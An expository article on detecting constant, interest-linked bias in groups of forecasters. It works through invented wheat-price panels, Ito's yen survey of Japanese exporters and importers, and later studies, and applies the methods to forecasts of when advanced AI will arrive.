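# Constant bias in groups of forecasters, and how to detect optimism that follows their interests

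## What a group's constant bias is, and what else can make groups disagree

A constant bias is an error that a group of people makes in the same direction, and by about the same amount, every time they forecast. Economists look for it in surveys that ask the same people the same questions every month. They are especially interested in groups whose forecasts favor what they stand to gain from. Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, found that Japanese exporters, who profit from a weak yen, kept forecasting a weaker yen than other firms did. Readers of forecasts about advanced AI have a similar worry, because many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that sell it. But a group's forecasts can match its interests for several reasons, some of which don't involve bias.

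### A panel with two groups

Suppose wheat growers and flour millers forecast the price of a tonne of wheat three months ahead, four times a year. A data set in which the same forecasters answer on several dates or several questions is called a panel. The invented forecasts below are group averages, in dollars.

| Date | Growers' forecast | Millers' forecast | Growers minus millers | Actual price | Growers' error | Millers' error |
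|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 212 | 206 | 6 | 200 | +12 | +6 |
| June | 216 | 211 | 5 | 210 | +6 | +1 |
| September | 205 | 198 | 7 | 190 | +15 | +8 |
| December | 223 | 217 | 6 | 220 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | 214 | 208 | 6 | 205 | +9 | +3 |

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the group guessed too high. The group gap is the average difference between one group's forecasts and another's, here six dollars. An analyst can also compare each group's average forecast with the whole panel's. If the two groups are the same size, the growers are three dollars above the panel's average and the millers are three dollars below it.

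A group's constant bias is the part of its forecast error that stays the same across dates and questions. The average errors in the table give an estimate of it, nine dollars too high for the growers and three too high for the millers. These are only estimates, partly because there are just four dates and partly because the two groups' errors rise and fall together. In September the price came in low and both groups missed by more than usual, while in December it came in high and both errors shrank. A surprise that moves everybody's error the same way on a given date is called a common shock. A run of such shocks in one direction would shift both averages even if neither group had a constant bias. Common shocks have little effect on the difference between the groups, which stays between 5 and 7 dollars over the year while the growers' error ranges from 3 to 15.

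This is because the actual price cancels when we subtract the millers' error from the growers' error, leaving only the difference between their forecasts. Anyone could therefore have filled in the gap column before knowing any prices, but they would have needed the prices to fill in the bias columns.

The gap does not determine which group is wrong. If the forecasts stayed the same but every actual price were nine dollars higher, the growers' average error would be zero and the millers would be six dollars too low on average. If the original prices were raised by six dollars instead, the growers would be three dollars too high on average and the millers three dollars too low. The gap is six dollars in all three cases. It fixes only the distance between the two biases, but two groups whose forecasts of the same prices differ by six dollars on average cannot both be right on average. For a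 question such as the arrival date of advanced AI, where the event has not happened, an analyst has only the forecasts, which are the left half of the table.

### The basic model

Behind the table stands a simple account of how each forecast comes about:

forecast = shared forecast + group constant + individual constant + noise

or, for forecaster *i* on date *t*,

F(i,t) = S(t) + g + a(i) + u(i,t)

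S(t) is the part of the forecast that everyone draws from the public information on that date. The group constant g is the same for all members of a group and does not change over time. The individual constant a(i) is how far one person's forecasts habitually are from the group's average, so within a group these constants average to zero. The noise u(i,t) covers slips, rounding and moods, and has no pattern. Ito used a version with a single constant per forecaster and treated a group's average as one more respondent. Splitting the constant in two makes it easier to see when an apparent group tendency comes from one member. In a group of three, a single grower who always forecasts 18 dollars above everyone else produces the whole six-dollar gap.

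Ito's next step is what makes the model practical. He let the constants average to zero over the whole panel, so that any lean common to all the forecasters ends up inside S(t), and then subtracted the panel's average forecast on each date from each individual forecast. S(t) drops out:

F(i,t) − panel average(t) = g + a(i) + noise

The analyst therefore does not need to know how the forecasters think about wheat or yen, so long as they share the method and the information. But a group constant measured this way is relative to the panel, and the panel as a whole may be off. In the wheat example, g is +3 for the growers and −3 for the millers whatever the price turns out to be. To get a group's constant bias, the analyst has to add the panel's average error, which cannot be calculated without outcomes. With the prices in the table, the panel's average forecast is six dollars too high, so the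 biases are 6 + 3 = 9 for the growers and 6 − 3 = 3 for the millers. If prices were nine dollars higher, the average forecast would be three dollars too low, and the same group constants would give biases of 0 and −6.

### Constants, reactions and scatter

A gap that persists for a year need not be constant. Imagine a group of grain traders who extrapolate by taking the millers' forecast and adding 60 percent of the latest price change. If prices rise by 10, 20, 5 and 5 dollars ahead of a year's four survey dates, the traders forecast 6, 12, 3 and 3 dollars above the millers. Their average gap is six dollars, the same as the growers'. But if prices fall by the same amounts the next year, the traders will average six dollars below the millers, while the growers will still be six dollars above. The traders react differently to news but have no standing preference for high numbers, which a sample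 from a rising market would not show.

Researchers can separate the two by giving each group its own response to recent price changes as well as its own constant, and seeing which accounts for the difference. Ito did this with the two latest changes in the exchange rate and found that his exporters differed from the panel in the constant. Different reactions can matter in practice, however. Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, used a survey of professional forecasters and built a model in which people respond differently to the same public information, which widens the disagreement among them. The same thing seems likely in AI forecasting, since there is a great deal of news and most of it in recent years has pointed in the same direction. If developers move their dates further than others do after each new model, a survey taken after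 several strong releases will show a gap that looks permanent.

Random scatter is easier to deal with because it does not repeat. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) sorted private-sector forecasters of the US economy into thirds each year, from most to least optimistic, using a monthly survey from 1991 to 2008. If differences of opinion were random scatter, a forecaster in the most optimistic third one year would have about a 33 percent chance of being there the next. For forecasts of economic growth up to a year ahead, forecasters in that third stayed there 63 percent of the time, and those in the most pessimistic third stayed there 45 percent of the time. For forecasts more than a year ahead, forecasters in every third stayed there more than half of the time.

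Disagreement was widest for forecasts two years out, where new information helps least. Patton and Timmermann concluded that the forecasters had different models of the economy or different priors (beliefs held before the news came in), an explanation that doesn't involve anyone's interests. A person can be the most pessimistic forecaster in the survey for a decade because of a view about long-run growth that earns them nothing. Persistence is therefore good evidence that a forecaster has a constant bias, but poor evidence that a motive causes it.

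### Which direction counts as optimism

Optimism here depends on the forecaster's interests, unlike in surveys of the economy, where an optimist is anyone who expects high growth. Interest-linked optimism is a constant bias toward the outcome, or toward the reported forecast, from which the group gains. Growers gain from high wheat prices and millers from low ones, so an optimistic grower's forecast is too high and an optimistic miller's is too low. With the prices in the table, the growers are optimistic, with forecasts nine dollars too high. The millers are not, because they also forecast above the actual price, against their own interest. The gap between the two groups shows only that the millers forecast lower prices than the growers. If actual prices had been nine dollars higher, the gap would have been the same, but the growers would have been accurate and the millers' forecasts would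 have been too low, making the millers the optimists.

The words "or toward the reported forecast" matter because a group can gain from a forecast without gaining from the event. A growers' association might publish a high figure hoping to raise contract prices. An organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI may fear an early arrival but gain attention and donations by forecasting one. Anyone testing for optimism therefore has to decide whether they mean bias toward the event a group hopes for or toward the forecast it benefits from publishing.

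They also have to decide before looking at the data. If a group leans one way by luck, a direction chosen in advance will match the lean half of the time, but one chosen afterwards can always be made to match, because a group's interests are usually mixed enough to justify either direction. Ito's paper has a mild example. After finding that Japanese trading companies leaned toward a strong yen, he explained in a footnote that the largest of them, which might have seemed neutral, handled somewhat more imports than exports. The explanation may well be correct, but it came after the result, so it deserves less weight than the prediction about exporters, whose interest is plain.

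The temptation is much greater with AI dates. An early date can help a company raise money, because investors pay for a product that is nearly here. It can also help a safety organisation that wants a hearing from governments, a university centre that offers advice on the coming disruption, or a commentator who has spent years arguing against a well-known sceptic. A late date helps the sceptic. It can also help a company that wants regulators to take their time, or a researcher who fears that the field will lose its funding if it promises too much. Some groups could benefit from either, so an analyst who hasn't said in advance which way each group's interests point can explain any gap that turns up.

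Even a written contract does not always show whether a party would gain from an earlier or later date. OpenAI and Microsoft tied part of their partnership to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, their revenue-sharing agreement would last until an independent panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. On that term alone, OpenAI gained from an early date and Microsoft from a late one. Under the previous terms, OpenAI could declare AGI by itself, and Fortune (2025) described reports that Microsoft feared it would do so prematurely. Yet Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and an early breakthrough might have raised the value of that holding by more than Microsoft lost in payments. Anyone who recorded in advance that Microsoft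 would gain from a later date would have been judging that its stake in the payments was larger than its stake in OpenAI's value.

The stake was also temporary, because OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap. In a panel that runs from before that month to after it, the two groups keep their names but lose one of their reasons to prefer a particular forecast date, so the statement of direction needs to be dated too.

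### Other reasons for a gap

Suppose the growers forecast six dollars above the millers year after year, and the analyst predicted beforehand that they would be higher. Six explanations are still possible, and more than one may be true. In two of them, motivated belief and strategic reporting, the growers' interest itself raises their forecasts.

- The growers may have private information, relevant evidence that the millers or the analyst lack, such as the state of their own fields. This is the usual defence of AI developers, who see unreleased models, though there is a proof that such knowledge should not leave a gap that stays the same on every date.
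- Under motivated belief the growers sincerely expect what they would like to happen. They would put their own money on the figure they gave.
- In strategic reporting they state a forecast that differs from their belief because of its effect on others. Moving the market is only one possible aim: Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, also model forecasters who want a reputation or want to win a contest for accuracy.
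- Costs of error may be unequal: a miller's purchasing manager who answers for every overspend and hears nothing about an underspend does well to forecast a little high, and that would explain why the millers in the table err against their own interest. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the standard tests of rationality can hardly tell such a forecaster from an irrational one.
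- Selection means that people joined the group because they already held its typical view. Farmers who expect dear wheat plant wheat, and an engineer who thinks AGI is close has more reason than a doubter to take a job at a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable general AI models.
- The groups may read the question differently, with growers quoting the price at the farm gate and millers the price at the mill. AGI invites this more than wheat does: in Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the term stands in one place for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and in another for systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, and two forecasters with identical expectations could give those two events very different dates.

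## Exporters and importers forecasting the yen

A weak yen is good for a Japanese company that sells cars in America, because the company pays its workers in yen and each dollar it earns buys more yen. A company that buys oil abroad and sells it in Japan wants a strong yen, because it pays its suppliers in dollars. In the 1980s a telephone survey in Tokyo collected exchange rate forecasts from both kinds of company. Ito could therefore study a real case like that of the growers and the millers, in which two groups with opposite interests forecast the same price on the same day.

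### Forty-four firms, twice a month

The Japan Center for International Finance started the survey in May 1985. It telephoned foreign exchange experts at a fixed list of companies in the middle and at the end of each month, and asked them to forecast the dollar's price in yen one, three and six months ahead. The list had 42 companies at first and 44 from that summer: 15 banks and brokers, nine exporters, six trading companies, five importers, five life insurers and four securities firms. Ito used the first 51 surveys, which run to June 1987.

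Every company on the list answered every time, so a change in a group's average could not come from a change in who responded. A rival survey by Money Market Services had about 60 experts on its list but reached only 30 to 40 of them on a given date. It also covered only banks and other financial firms, so it included no exporters such as carmakers.

The day after each survey, the Center sent its members the average forecast of the whole panel and of each industry. An exporter could therefore see twice a month that exporters expected a weaker yen than everyone else did, so ignorance of the others' forecasts does not explain why the groups differed.

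The two years were unusual for the yen. In the Plaza Agreement of September 1985, the governments of five large economies agreed to bring the dollar down. Ito (1993) reports in *Short-run and Long-run Expectations of the Yen/Dollar Exchange Rate* that the dollar fell almost continuously, from about 250 yen in mid-1985 to 140 in mid-1987.

### From forecasts to leans

The survey measures the dollar's price in yen, so a higher number means a weaker yen. On average over the 51 dates, the whole panel expected the dollar to lose 1.420 percent of its value within a month, while the exporters expected it to lose 0.775 percent. The difference, 0.645 percentage points toward a weaker yen, is the exporters' group constant at the one-month horizon.

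To get this number, Ito subtracted the panel's average forecast from the exporters' forecast on each of 51 dates, which removes the shared forecast, and averaged the differences. If the differences vary widely from date to date, their average could easily be above zero by luck, but not if they are all close to 0.6. The standard error measures this uncertainty, and here it is about 0.075. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which was 8.55 for the exporters. If the true constant were zero, a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction would turn up in about one sample in twenty. For some groups, each date's difference resembled the previous one, so Ito adjusted the calculation to allow for this.

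The table gives each group's lean relative to the panel, in percentage points, with t-statistics in brackets. Plus means a weaker yen.

| Group | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | +0.645 (8.55) | +1.294 (12.68) | +1.832 (6.11) |
| Importers | −0.517 (−3.76) | −0.079 (−0.29) | −0.434 (−1.39) |
| Trading companies | −0.536 (−4.98) | −1.022 (−7.56) | −0.908 (−2.57) |
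| Banks and brokers | +0.017 (0.25) | −0.228 (−1.28) | −0.941 (−5.74) |
| Securities firms | +0.305 (1.25) | +0.561 (1.62) | +0.743 (1.47) |
| Life insurers | −0.326 (−1.54) | −0.815 (−1.93) | +0.301 (0.54) |
| Exporters minus importers | 1.162 (6.73) | 1.399 (6.09) | 2.271 (4.19) |

The evidence of bias is very clear for exporters and much weaker for importers. At every horizon, exporters leaned toward the weak yen they wanted, and their lean was almost three times as large at six months as at one month. At one month, importers leaned toward the strong yen they wanted, but at three months they were indistinguishable from the panel, and at six months their lean could have been due to chance. The gap between the two groups is large at all three horizons, but at three and six months nearly all of it comes from the exporters.

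Trading companies make a better contrast with the exporters at three and six months, where the gaps between the two groups were 2.365 and 2.744 points. But the trading companies' interest was less clear. At the nine largest, imports made up 23.6 percent of revenue in 1983 and exports 20.0 percent, which gave them only a weak reason to hope for a strong yen.

Interests alone do not easily explain the banks' bias. Their six-month forecasts were biased toward a strong yen by 0.941 points, slightly more than the trading companies' forecasts, and with a larger t-statistic. A bank may gain from either a strong or a weak yen, depending on its position in the currency market, and nobody had predicted a bias for the banks. If a group with no obvious stake can have a bias of almost a point, some of the exporters' 1.8-point bias may also have come from something other than their stake.

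The Center let Ito use the individual answers on condition that the companies stayed anonymous, so he could not sort them by industry and had to rely on the industry averages that the Center calculated. Still, the exporters' average lean of 0.645 points at the one-month horizon could not have come from just one of the nine firms. That firm would have had to be 5.8 points above the panel, and the most extreme of all 44 firms was less than three points above it. By the same reasoning, at least four exporters must have leaned toward a weak yen at six months. Such leans were common across the panel, where about half of the 44 firms at each horizon had an individual constant too large to be luck.

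### A constant or a slow reaction

The yen rose for most of the two years, so the exporters' lean could have come from reacting differently to a rising yen. Ito tested for this at all three horizons, first with the latest change in the exchange rate and then with the latest two, for a total of six tests per group.

He first tested whether the exporters could have had the same constant and the same reactions to recent changes as everyone else. He could reject this in all six tests, since luck alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand. He then let the constant differ and tested whether the reactions could be the same. The probabilities ranged from 0.044 to 0.831. Only the lowest is under the usual threshold of 0.05, and one such result in six tests is not remarkable. For the trading companies, none of the six was below 0.16. Both groups thus reacted to recent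 changes much as the panel did, but with a different constant.

However, the test accounts only for the two latest changes in the yen, which cover recent weeks. Suppose a forecaster expects the yen to drift back toward its level of a year ago. During a two-year climb, that level is always weaker than today's, so the forecaster will expect too weak a yen on every date, whatever happened in the past few weeks. Most of this error will appear in the regression's constant. In a sample where the yen mostly rises, it is therefore hard to distinguish exporters who were slow to believe in the new exchange rate from exporters who hoped it would not last.

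### Who turned out to be right

The group constants measure how far each group's forecasts differed from the panel's, but the panel's forecasts were badly wrong. The figures below are the average percentage changes in the dollar's price in yen that the groups expected, and the changes that followed.

| | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters expected | −0.8 | −0.1 | about +1.8 |
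| Importers expected | −1.9 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Trading companies expected | −2.0 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| Whole panel expected | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Actual change | −2.1 | −6.0 | −12.0 |

In their one-month forecasts, the importers predicted what they wished for, but their average error was little more than a tenth of a point. The exporters' average error was 1.3 points. Both groups erred on average toward a weak yen, which only the exporters wanted. Judged by the outcomes of these two years, the exporters were optimists, but the importers, like the millers, were not.

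At the longer horizons, all the firms erred in the same direction. Each of the 44 underestimated the yen's three-month rise on average. At six months, the exporters expected the yen to fall, but it rose by 12 percent, an error of almost 14 percentage points. Less than two points of that error were specific to the exporters, and the whole panel shared the other 12. The 51 surveys effectively covered only one event, a currency realignment that market participants had not expected. Any estimate of the exporters' absolute bias depends heavily on that event.

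The importers' accuracy at one month does not show that they read the market well either, because a group that always leans toward a strong yen will do well on average in any period when the yen is strong. Ito also checked whether the groups' expectations moved with the outcomes. If a group forecasts well, then when it expects a rise one point larger than usual, the actual rise should also be about one point larger, a slope of 1. At the one-month horizon the slope was 0.00 for the exporters, −0.14 for the importers and −0.79 for the trading companies. When the trading companies expected an especially large rise in the yen, the yen tended to rise less. These estimates are imprecise, and the exporters' slope could still be compatible with good forecasting, but the trading companies' slope could not, even though their average forecast was the closest of all.

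The exporters' bias could cost them money if they acted on it. A company that will receive dollars in three months can sell them now at the forward rate, a price fixed today for delivery later. That rate implied that the dollar would fall by 0.43 percent, while the exporters expected it to fall by only 0.14 percent. By their own forecast, they would do slightly better by keeping their dollars, which is consistent with the fact that they did hold dollars. The dollar then fell by 6 percent, so an exporter who waited lost about 5.5 percent compared with selling forward.

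### Why exporters might expect a weak yen

Ito called the pattern "wishful expectations" and gave the label more prominence in later versions of the paper. The 1988 summary lists three main findings, and wishful expectations are not among them. They are the second of four in the 1989 version and in the article Ito published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990.

The simplest explanation is that the forecasters surveyed by telephone mixed their hopes with their judgment. In this view, their mistakes were honest, but exporters erred toward a weak yen. Ito found this explanation straightforward but also looked for deeper reasons.

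One of them lies in company accounting. Japanese manufacturers and trading companies usually set an in-house exchange rate for the sales department's calculations. Management may assume a slightly weaker yen to encourage the sales staff, since a sale in America looks better at 150 yen to the dollar than at 140. The foreign exchange expert who answered the survey did not work in sales, but the house rate may have influenced the answer. On this account, nobody needs to be deceived about the yen, because the expert adopts a number that the company chose for another purpose.

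Economists are more likely to suspect manipulation than wishful thinking. The Center released the panel's average to the press. If the market took the average seriously, exporters could report a slightly weaker yen than they expected, which might lead other traders to sell yen and so help weaken it. Importers would anticipate this and report a stronger yen than they expected. In equilibrium, the average might be accurate even though both groups had distorted their answers. Exporters' forecasts would still be biased toward a weaker yen and importers' toward a stronger one, just as they would be under wishful thinking.

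Ito did not find this explanation convincing. One firm among 44 can hardly move the average unless it gives an answer so extreme that the Center would notice. The exporters might move it unnoticed if they acted together, but that would be hard to organise because the Center kept the list of respondents secret. And if other traders understood that exporters and importers had reasons to lie, they would ignore the survey, so lying would be pointless. The figures support his first objection. Leaving out all nine exporters would have changed the Center's one-month average by about 0.17 points, in a period when the dollar was losing 2 percent in an average month. At six months the change would have been about half a point, which is less negligible.

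His remaining explanation is compatible with rational forecasting. People who start with a strong belief in a weak yen and learn slowly will keep forecasting a weak yen for some time after the evidence has turned. This explains a lean that lasts two years, but not why exporters started with that belief and importers with a different one, so their interests are still needed to explain the starting beliefs. He thought private information was an unlikely cause, since the important news about exchange rates is mostly common knowledge, and ended by suggesting that market participants might be naive.

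### After 1987

Slow learning and wishful thinking lead to different forecasts once the yen stops rising. A slow learner eventually catches up and may then overshoot, while a wishful exporter goes on expecting a weaker yen than the others do. Ito later divided the Center's survey results, which by then ran to August 1993, into two-year periods. Between 1985 and 1987 the panel's one-month forecasts underestimated the yen's rise by 0.8 percent on average. From 1987 to 1989 the panel overestimated it by 1.2 percent, because respondents had finally come to expect large rises and the yen stood still. Ito warned that the standard errors were large.

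He did not break these later errors down by industry. If both groups had kept their leans from the first two years, the exporters' forecasts for 1987 to 1989 would have been about 0.6 points too strong for the yen and the importers' about 1.7 points too strong. The exporters would have been more accurate, despite their wishful forecasts. Over all four years, the exporters' forecasts would have been about 0.4 points too weak and the importers' about 0.7 points too strong, so both groups would have erred in the direction of their interests. Adding the two later years would have made the importers look optimistic, even though their behavior had not changed.

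Elliott and Ito (1998), in *Heterogeneous Expectations and Tests of Efficiency in the Yen/Dollar Forward Exchange Rate*, repeated the original estimate on 42 of the firms, using eleven years of data to May 1996. They found that 17 firms differed from the panel by more than chance would explain in their one-month forecasts, 13 in their three-month forecasts and 12 in their six-month forecasts. Chance alone would produce about two at each horizon. The share is lower than the half that differed in the first two years, but these constant biases were estimated over a decade in which the yen rose, levelled off and rose again, so they are harder to attribute to slow learning from a single event. Elliott and Ito give no results by industry, so their count shows that individual firms had lasting biases but not whose interests those biases matched.

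Elliott and Ito also checked whether the respondents took the survey seriously. They calculated what each firm would have earned by betting on its own forecasts, buying dollars forward when it expected a price above the forward rate and selling when it expected a lower one. On the one-month forecasts, only eight of the 42 firms would have lost money, although the profits were small and highly variable. Nearly all the firms had more variable errors than someone who always predicted no change, but betting on the no-change forecast would have earned less than betting on almost any firm's answers. This is better evidence against careless answers than against answers shaded toward a firm's interests, because a firm that adds half a percent to an honest forecast may still be on the right side of most bets.

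Bonham, Cohen and Abe (2006) re-examined the forecasts by industry most closely, in *The Rationality and Heterogeneity of Survey Forecasts of the Yen-Dollar Exchange Rate*. They worked with averages for four industry groups and criticised the regression of actual on expected changes that supplied the slopes above. They argued that it has little power, so it often misses a bias that exists, and that an unbiased forecast can fail its conditions. Using a more direct test on the forecast errors, they found much evidence that the one-month and three-month forecasts were unbiased over the longer period, although the forecasters had not made full use of the information they had. In every group, the six-month errors wandered with no tendency to return to a fixed level, so their average does not estimate a constant bias.

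Bonham and colleagues compared the four industries using a method that allows for common shocks and for forecasters who follow the herd, and whether the industries differed depended on the test. The regression of actual on expected changes showed no significant difference between them at any of the three horizons, but its low power may explain that result, and they gave it less weight. Their stronger tests rejected the hypothesis that the four industries' forecasts were rational, or irrational, in the same way. Where the exporters erred systematically, they still expected too weak a yen. The industries could have failed these stronger tests because they had different constant biases or because they reacted differently, so the longer record is better evidence that the groups differ than it is for any estimate of how biased each one was.

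A much larger survey, the Bank of Japan's Tankan, gives a different picture of exporters. Every quarter the bank asks about 9,000 firms for their business plans, including the exchange rate they predict. *What determines firms' predicted exchange rates?* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares these predictions with the outcomes for 12 manufacturing industries from 2004 to 2025. Manufacturers generally predicted a weaker yen than they got when it was rising, between about 2007 and 2012, and a stronger one when it was falling, from 2013 to 2015 and again from 2021 to 2025. In December 2025 a dollar cost almost 156 yen, and large manufacturers were predicting about 145.

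These firms' predictions lagged the market both when the yen was falling and when it was rising, whereas a constant bias toward a weak yen would have made them too weak in both cases. Large firms were slower than small ones to accept a falling yen and quicker to accept a rising one, so they took in bad news for exporters faster than good news. After adjusting for export share, profit margin and the level of the exchange rate, Liu and colleagues found that large manufacturers' average error was 4.7 percentage points greater when the yen was falling than at other times, compared with 3.1 points greater for small manufacturers. Among large firms, the more profitable ones also had larger errors.

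The two surveys measure slightly different things. The Tankan collects the predicted rate together with planned sales and profits, and a cautious finance department may prefer a plan that still works if the yen is strong. That would bias the predicted rate toward a stronger yen, the opposite of the bias Ito had in mind. His result also rests on a comparison between exporters and importers, which a survey of manufacturers does not contain. Exporters' forecasts could lag the market throughout and still predict a weaker yen than importers' forecasts on every date.

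## Why private information should not leave a constant gap

A group that knows more than others should forecast more accurately, but its forecasts should not be higher or lower than theirs on average. Growers who have inspected their fields will expect a higher wheat price than millers in some seasons and a lower one in others, and over many seasons the differences should cancel. If the growers' forecasts are six dollars higher every year, something other than knowledge of their fields must explain the gap. This conclusion depends on several premises, at least one of which often fails in real surveys.

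### How the differences cancel

Suppose that half of all harvests are poor and half are good. Wheat costs 240 dollars a tonne after a poor harvest and 180 after a good one, so the average price is 210. Both groups know this. The millers know nothing else and forecast 210 every season. The growers also inspect their fields, and four times out of five the look of the fields matches the harvest that follows. When the fields look poor, the growers put the chance of a poor harvest at 80 percent and forecast 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 180 = 228 dollars. When the fields look good, they forecast 192. Ten typical seasons look like this:

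| Fields look | Harvest | Seasons out of ten | Growers' forecast | Millers' forecast | Growers minus millers | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 4 | 228 | 210 | +18 | 240 |
| Poor | Good | 1 | 228 | 210 | +18 | 180 |
| Good | Good | 4 | 192 | 210 | −18 | 180 |
| Good | Poor | 1 | 192 | 210 | −18 | 240 |
| Average | | | 210 | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The growers' and millers' forecasts differ by 18 dollars in every season, but both average 210 dollars, the same as the average price. The growers' errors are smaller because they have better information, averaging about 19 dollars compared with 30 for the millers.

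The same thing happens with any signal. When the fields look poor, the growers forecast the average price that follows poor-looking fields, and likewise when they look good. Averaging these forecasts over all seasons just averages the price in two steps. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. If Y is the price and I is the information a group has when it forecasts, then

average of E(Y | I) = E(Y)

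where E(Y | I) is the mean of Y given that information. The right-hand side does not contain I, so it is the same for growers and millers, and the expected gap between them is zero. If the fields revealed the harvest perfectly, the two groups would differ by 30 dollars every season and the gap would still average zero.

The proof assumes that both groups report the mean of what they expect and start from the same prior. It also assumes that this prior matches the real frequencies and that there are enough separate outcomes for the averages to converge.

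### When the starting beliefs are wrong

If the prior that everyone shares is wrong, better information does leave a lasting gap. Suppose both groups believe that half of all harvests are poor, but the true share is a quarter. The average price is then 195 dollars, while the millers go on forecasting 210. The growers see poor-looking fields in only 35 percent of seasons, so their forecasts average 204.60 dollars. This average stays 5.40 dollars below the millers' forecast because the growers can correct part of the shared mistake using information the millers lack.

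The private-information defence is strongest if forecasters in general underestimate how fast AI improves. People who see unreleased models will then forecast faster progress than others on one question after another, because of what they know. But the defence requires the other group's forecasts to be further from the truth, which can be checked against outcomes, and that group to be slow to notice its error.

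Different priors also produce a gap, and it can last a long time. Suppose the growers start out believing that the long-run average price of wheat is 220 dollars and the millers believe it is 200. Each group holds its belief as firmly as if it had already seen 20 harvests. The true average is 210, and from now on both groups see the same prices. After T more harvests, the gap between their estimates is 400 / (20 + T) dollars. It starts at 20 dollars and is still 16.70 after four harvests, so an analyst with a few years of data would hardly see it move. It takes 20 harvests to fall to 10 dollars and 60 to fall to five.

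Real forecasters may learn even more slowly than that. Patton and Timmermann found no sign that the forecasters in their survey of the US economy were converging after 18 years. The half of the panel with more past forecasts disagreed among themselves about as much as the half with fewer.

Forecasters' wide disagreement at long horizons also counts against private information as the explanation. In their model, less than a third of what a forecaster knows about the economy today still matters after 24 months, so differences in current information should have less effect on distant forecasts. But the typical spread of growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points two years ahead and 0.07 one month ahead.

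Not every variable behaves this way. In *Fundamental Disagreement*, Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2013) found that professional forecasters disagree less about output growth at longer horizons, but more about the US central bank's interest rate. They also found that disagreement never disappears, even in long-run forecasts.

Learning also doesn't always lead people to agree. Patton and Timmermann cite a proof by Acemoglu and co-authors that people who are unsure how to interpret a signal need not agree even after an infinite series of identical signals. Two people who read the same AI benchmark results for years may be in this position if one sees them as steps toward general intelligence and the other as steps toward better test-taking.

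### When there are too few outcomes

Gaps between the two groups' forecasts take time to cancel out, and a rare event can make this take very long. Suppose that wheat costs 300 dollars in one year out of ten, because of a drought, and 200 dollars otherwise. The average is again 210 dollars, which the millers always forecast. The growers can see a drought coming and forecast the price exactly, so their forecast is 10 dollars below the millers' in nine years out of ten and 90 dollars above it in the tenth.

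The chance of seeing no drought in four years is 66 percent, and in ten years it is 35 percent. In a sample without a drought, the growers' forecasts are lower by exactly 10 dollars every time. The standard error of the gap is zero, so a t-test would treat the gap as certain. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes does not help either, because the millers look biased by 10 dollars when they have only allowed for a drought that didn't come. Economists call this a peso problem because traders in the early 1970s allowed for a devaluation of the Mexican peso that did not happen until 1976.

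Asking repeatedly about a single event has a similar effect. Suppose an interviewer surveys both groups about the same coming harvest in each of six months. If the fields look poor, the growers' forecast will be 18 dollars higher than the millers' all six times. The six surveys amount to one observation, because the same private knowledge enters every answer. The gap also shouldn't average zero for any one outcome, because the better-informed group should on average lean toward the truth. When the harvest is going to be poor, the growers' forecast averages 220.80 dollars, which is 10.80 above the millers', and when it is going to be good, the growers' forecast averages 10.80 below.

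Ito acknowledged that forecasters with rational expectations might differ persistently because they have private information. This could explain a lasting gap in a sample dominated by one long rise in the yen, but not a gap that persists over many separate movements. In repeated surveys about when advanced AI will arrive, forecasters are predicting the same event each time, so private information could sustain a gap between them until it happens.

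### Dates, medians and long tails

Surveys about when a technology will arrive usually ask for a median, the year by which the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The law of iterated expectations applies to means but fails for medians when the quantity is skewed. Deriving the size of this failure requires no survey data.

Waiting times are skewed, because a wait of 10 years can run over by 50 but cannot fall short by more than 10. A common way to describe them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Suppose the waits for many different inventions have a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, so that about two in three fall between 3.7 and 27 years. An uninformed group answers 10 years every time. An informed group has a signal that explains half of the variance of the logarithm:

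ln T = ln 10 + X + Z

Here T is the wait, X is what the informed group learns from the signal, and Z is what remains unknown. X and Z are independent, each with mean zero and variance ½. The informed group's median is 10 × e^X. A signal one standard deviation late raises this median to about 20 years, and an equally strong early signal lowers it to about five. These are equal proportional changes from 10, but 20 and five average 12.5. Over all possible signals, the informed group's medians average 10 × e^(1/4), or 12.8 years, 28 percent longer than the uninformed group's median of 10 years.

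| | Uninformed group | Informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the medians | 10.0 years | 12.8 years |
| Average taken in logarithms, converted back | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Middle value of the medians | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Average of the means | 16.5 years | 16.5 years |
| Waits longer than the median given | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Neither group is biased. Half of all waits turn out longer than each group's median, as they should, and the gap disappears when the errors are measured in logarithms. But an analyst who averaged the errors in years would conclude that both groups expect inventions too early, the uninformed group by 6.5 years and the informed group by 3.6.

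In general, the informed group's average is longer by a factor of e^(R²σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation and R² is the share of the log variance that the signal explains. If the signal explains half the variance, the average is 6 percent longer when σ is 0.5 and 76 percent longer when σ is 1.5, so the problem is worst for the most uncertain questions.

Scatter within a group can also create a gap between groups' averages in a single survey. If three members of one group all answer 10 years, and three members of another answer 5, 10 and 20, the second group's average is 11.7 years, even though the median answer in both groups is 10.

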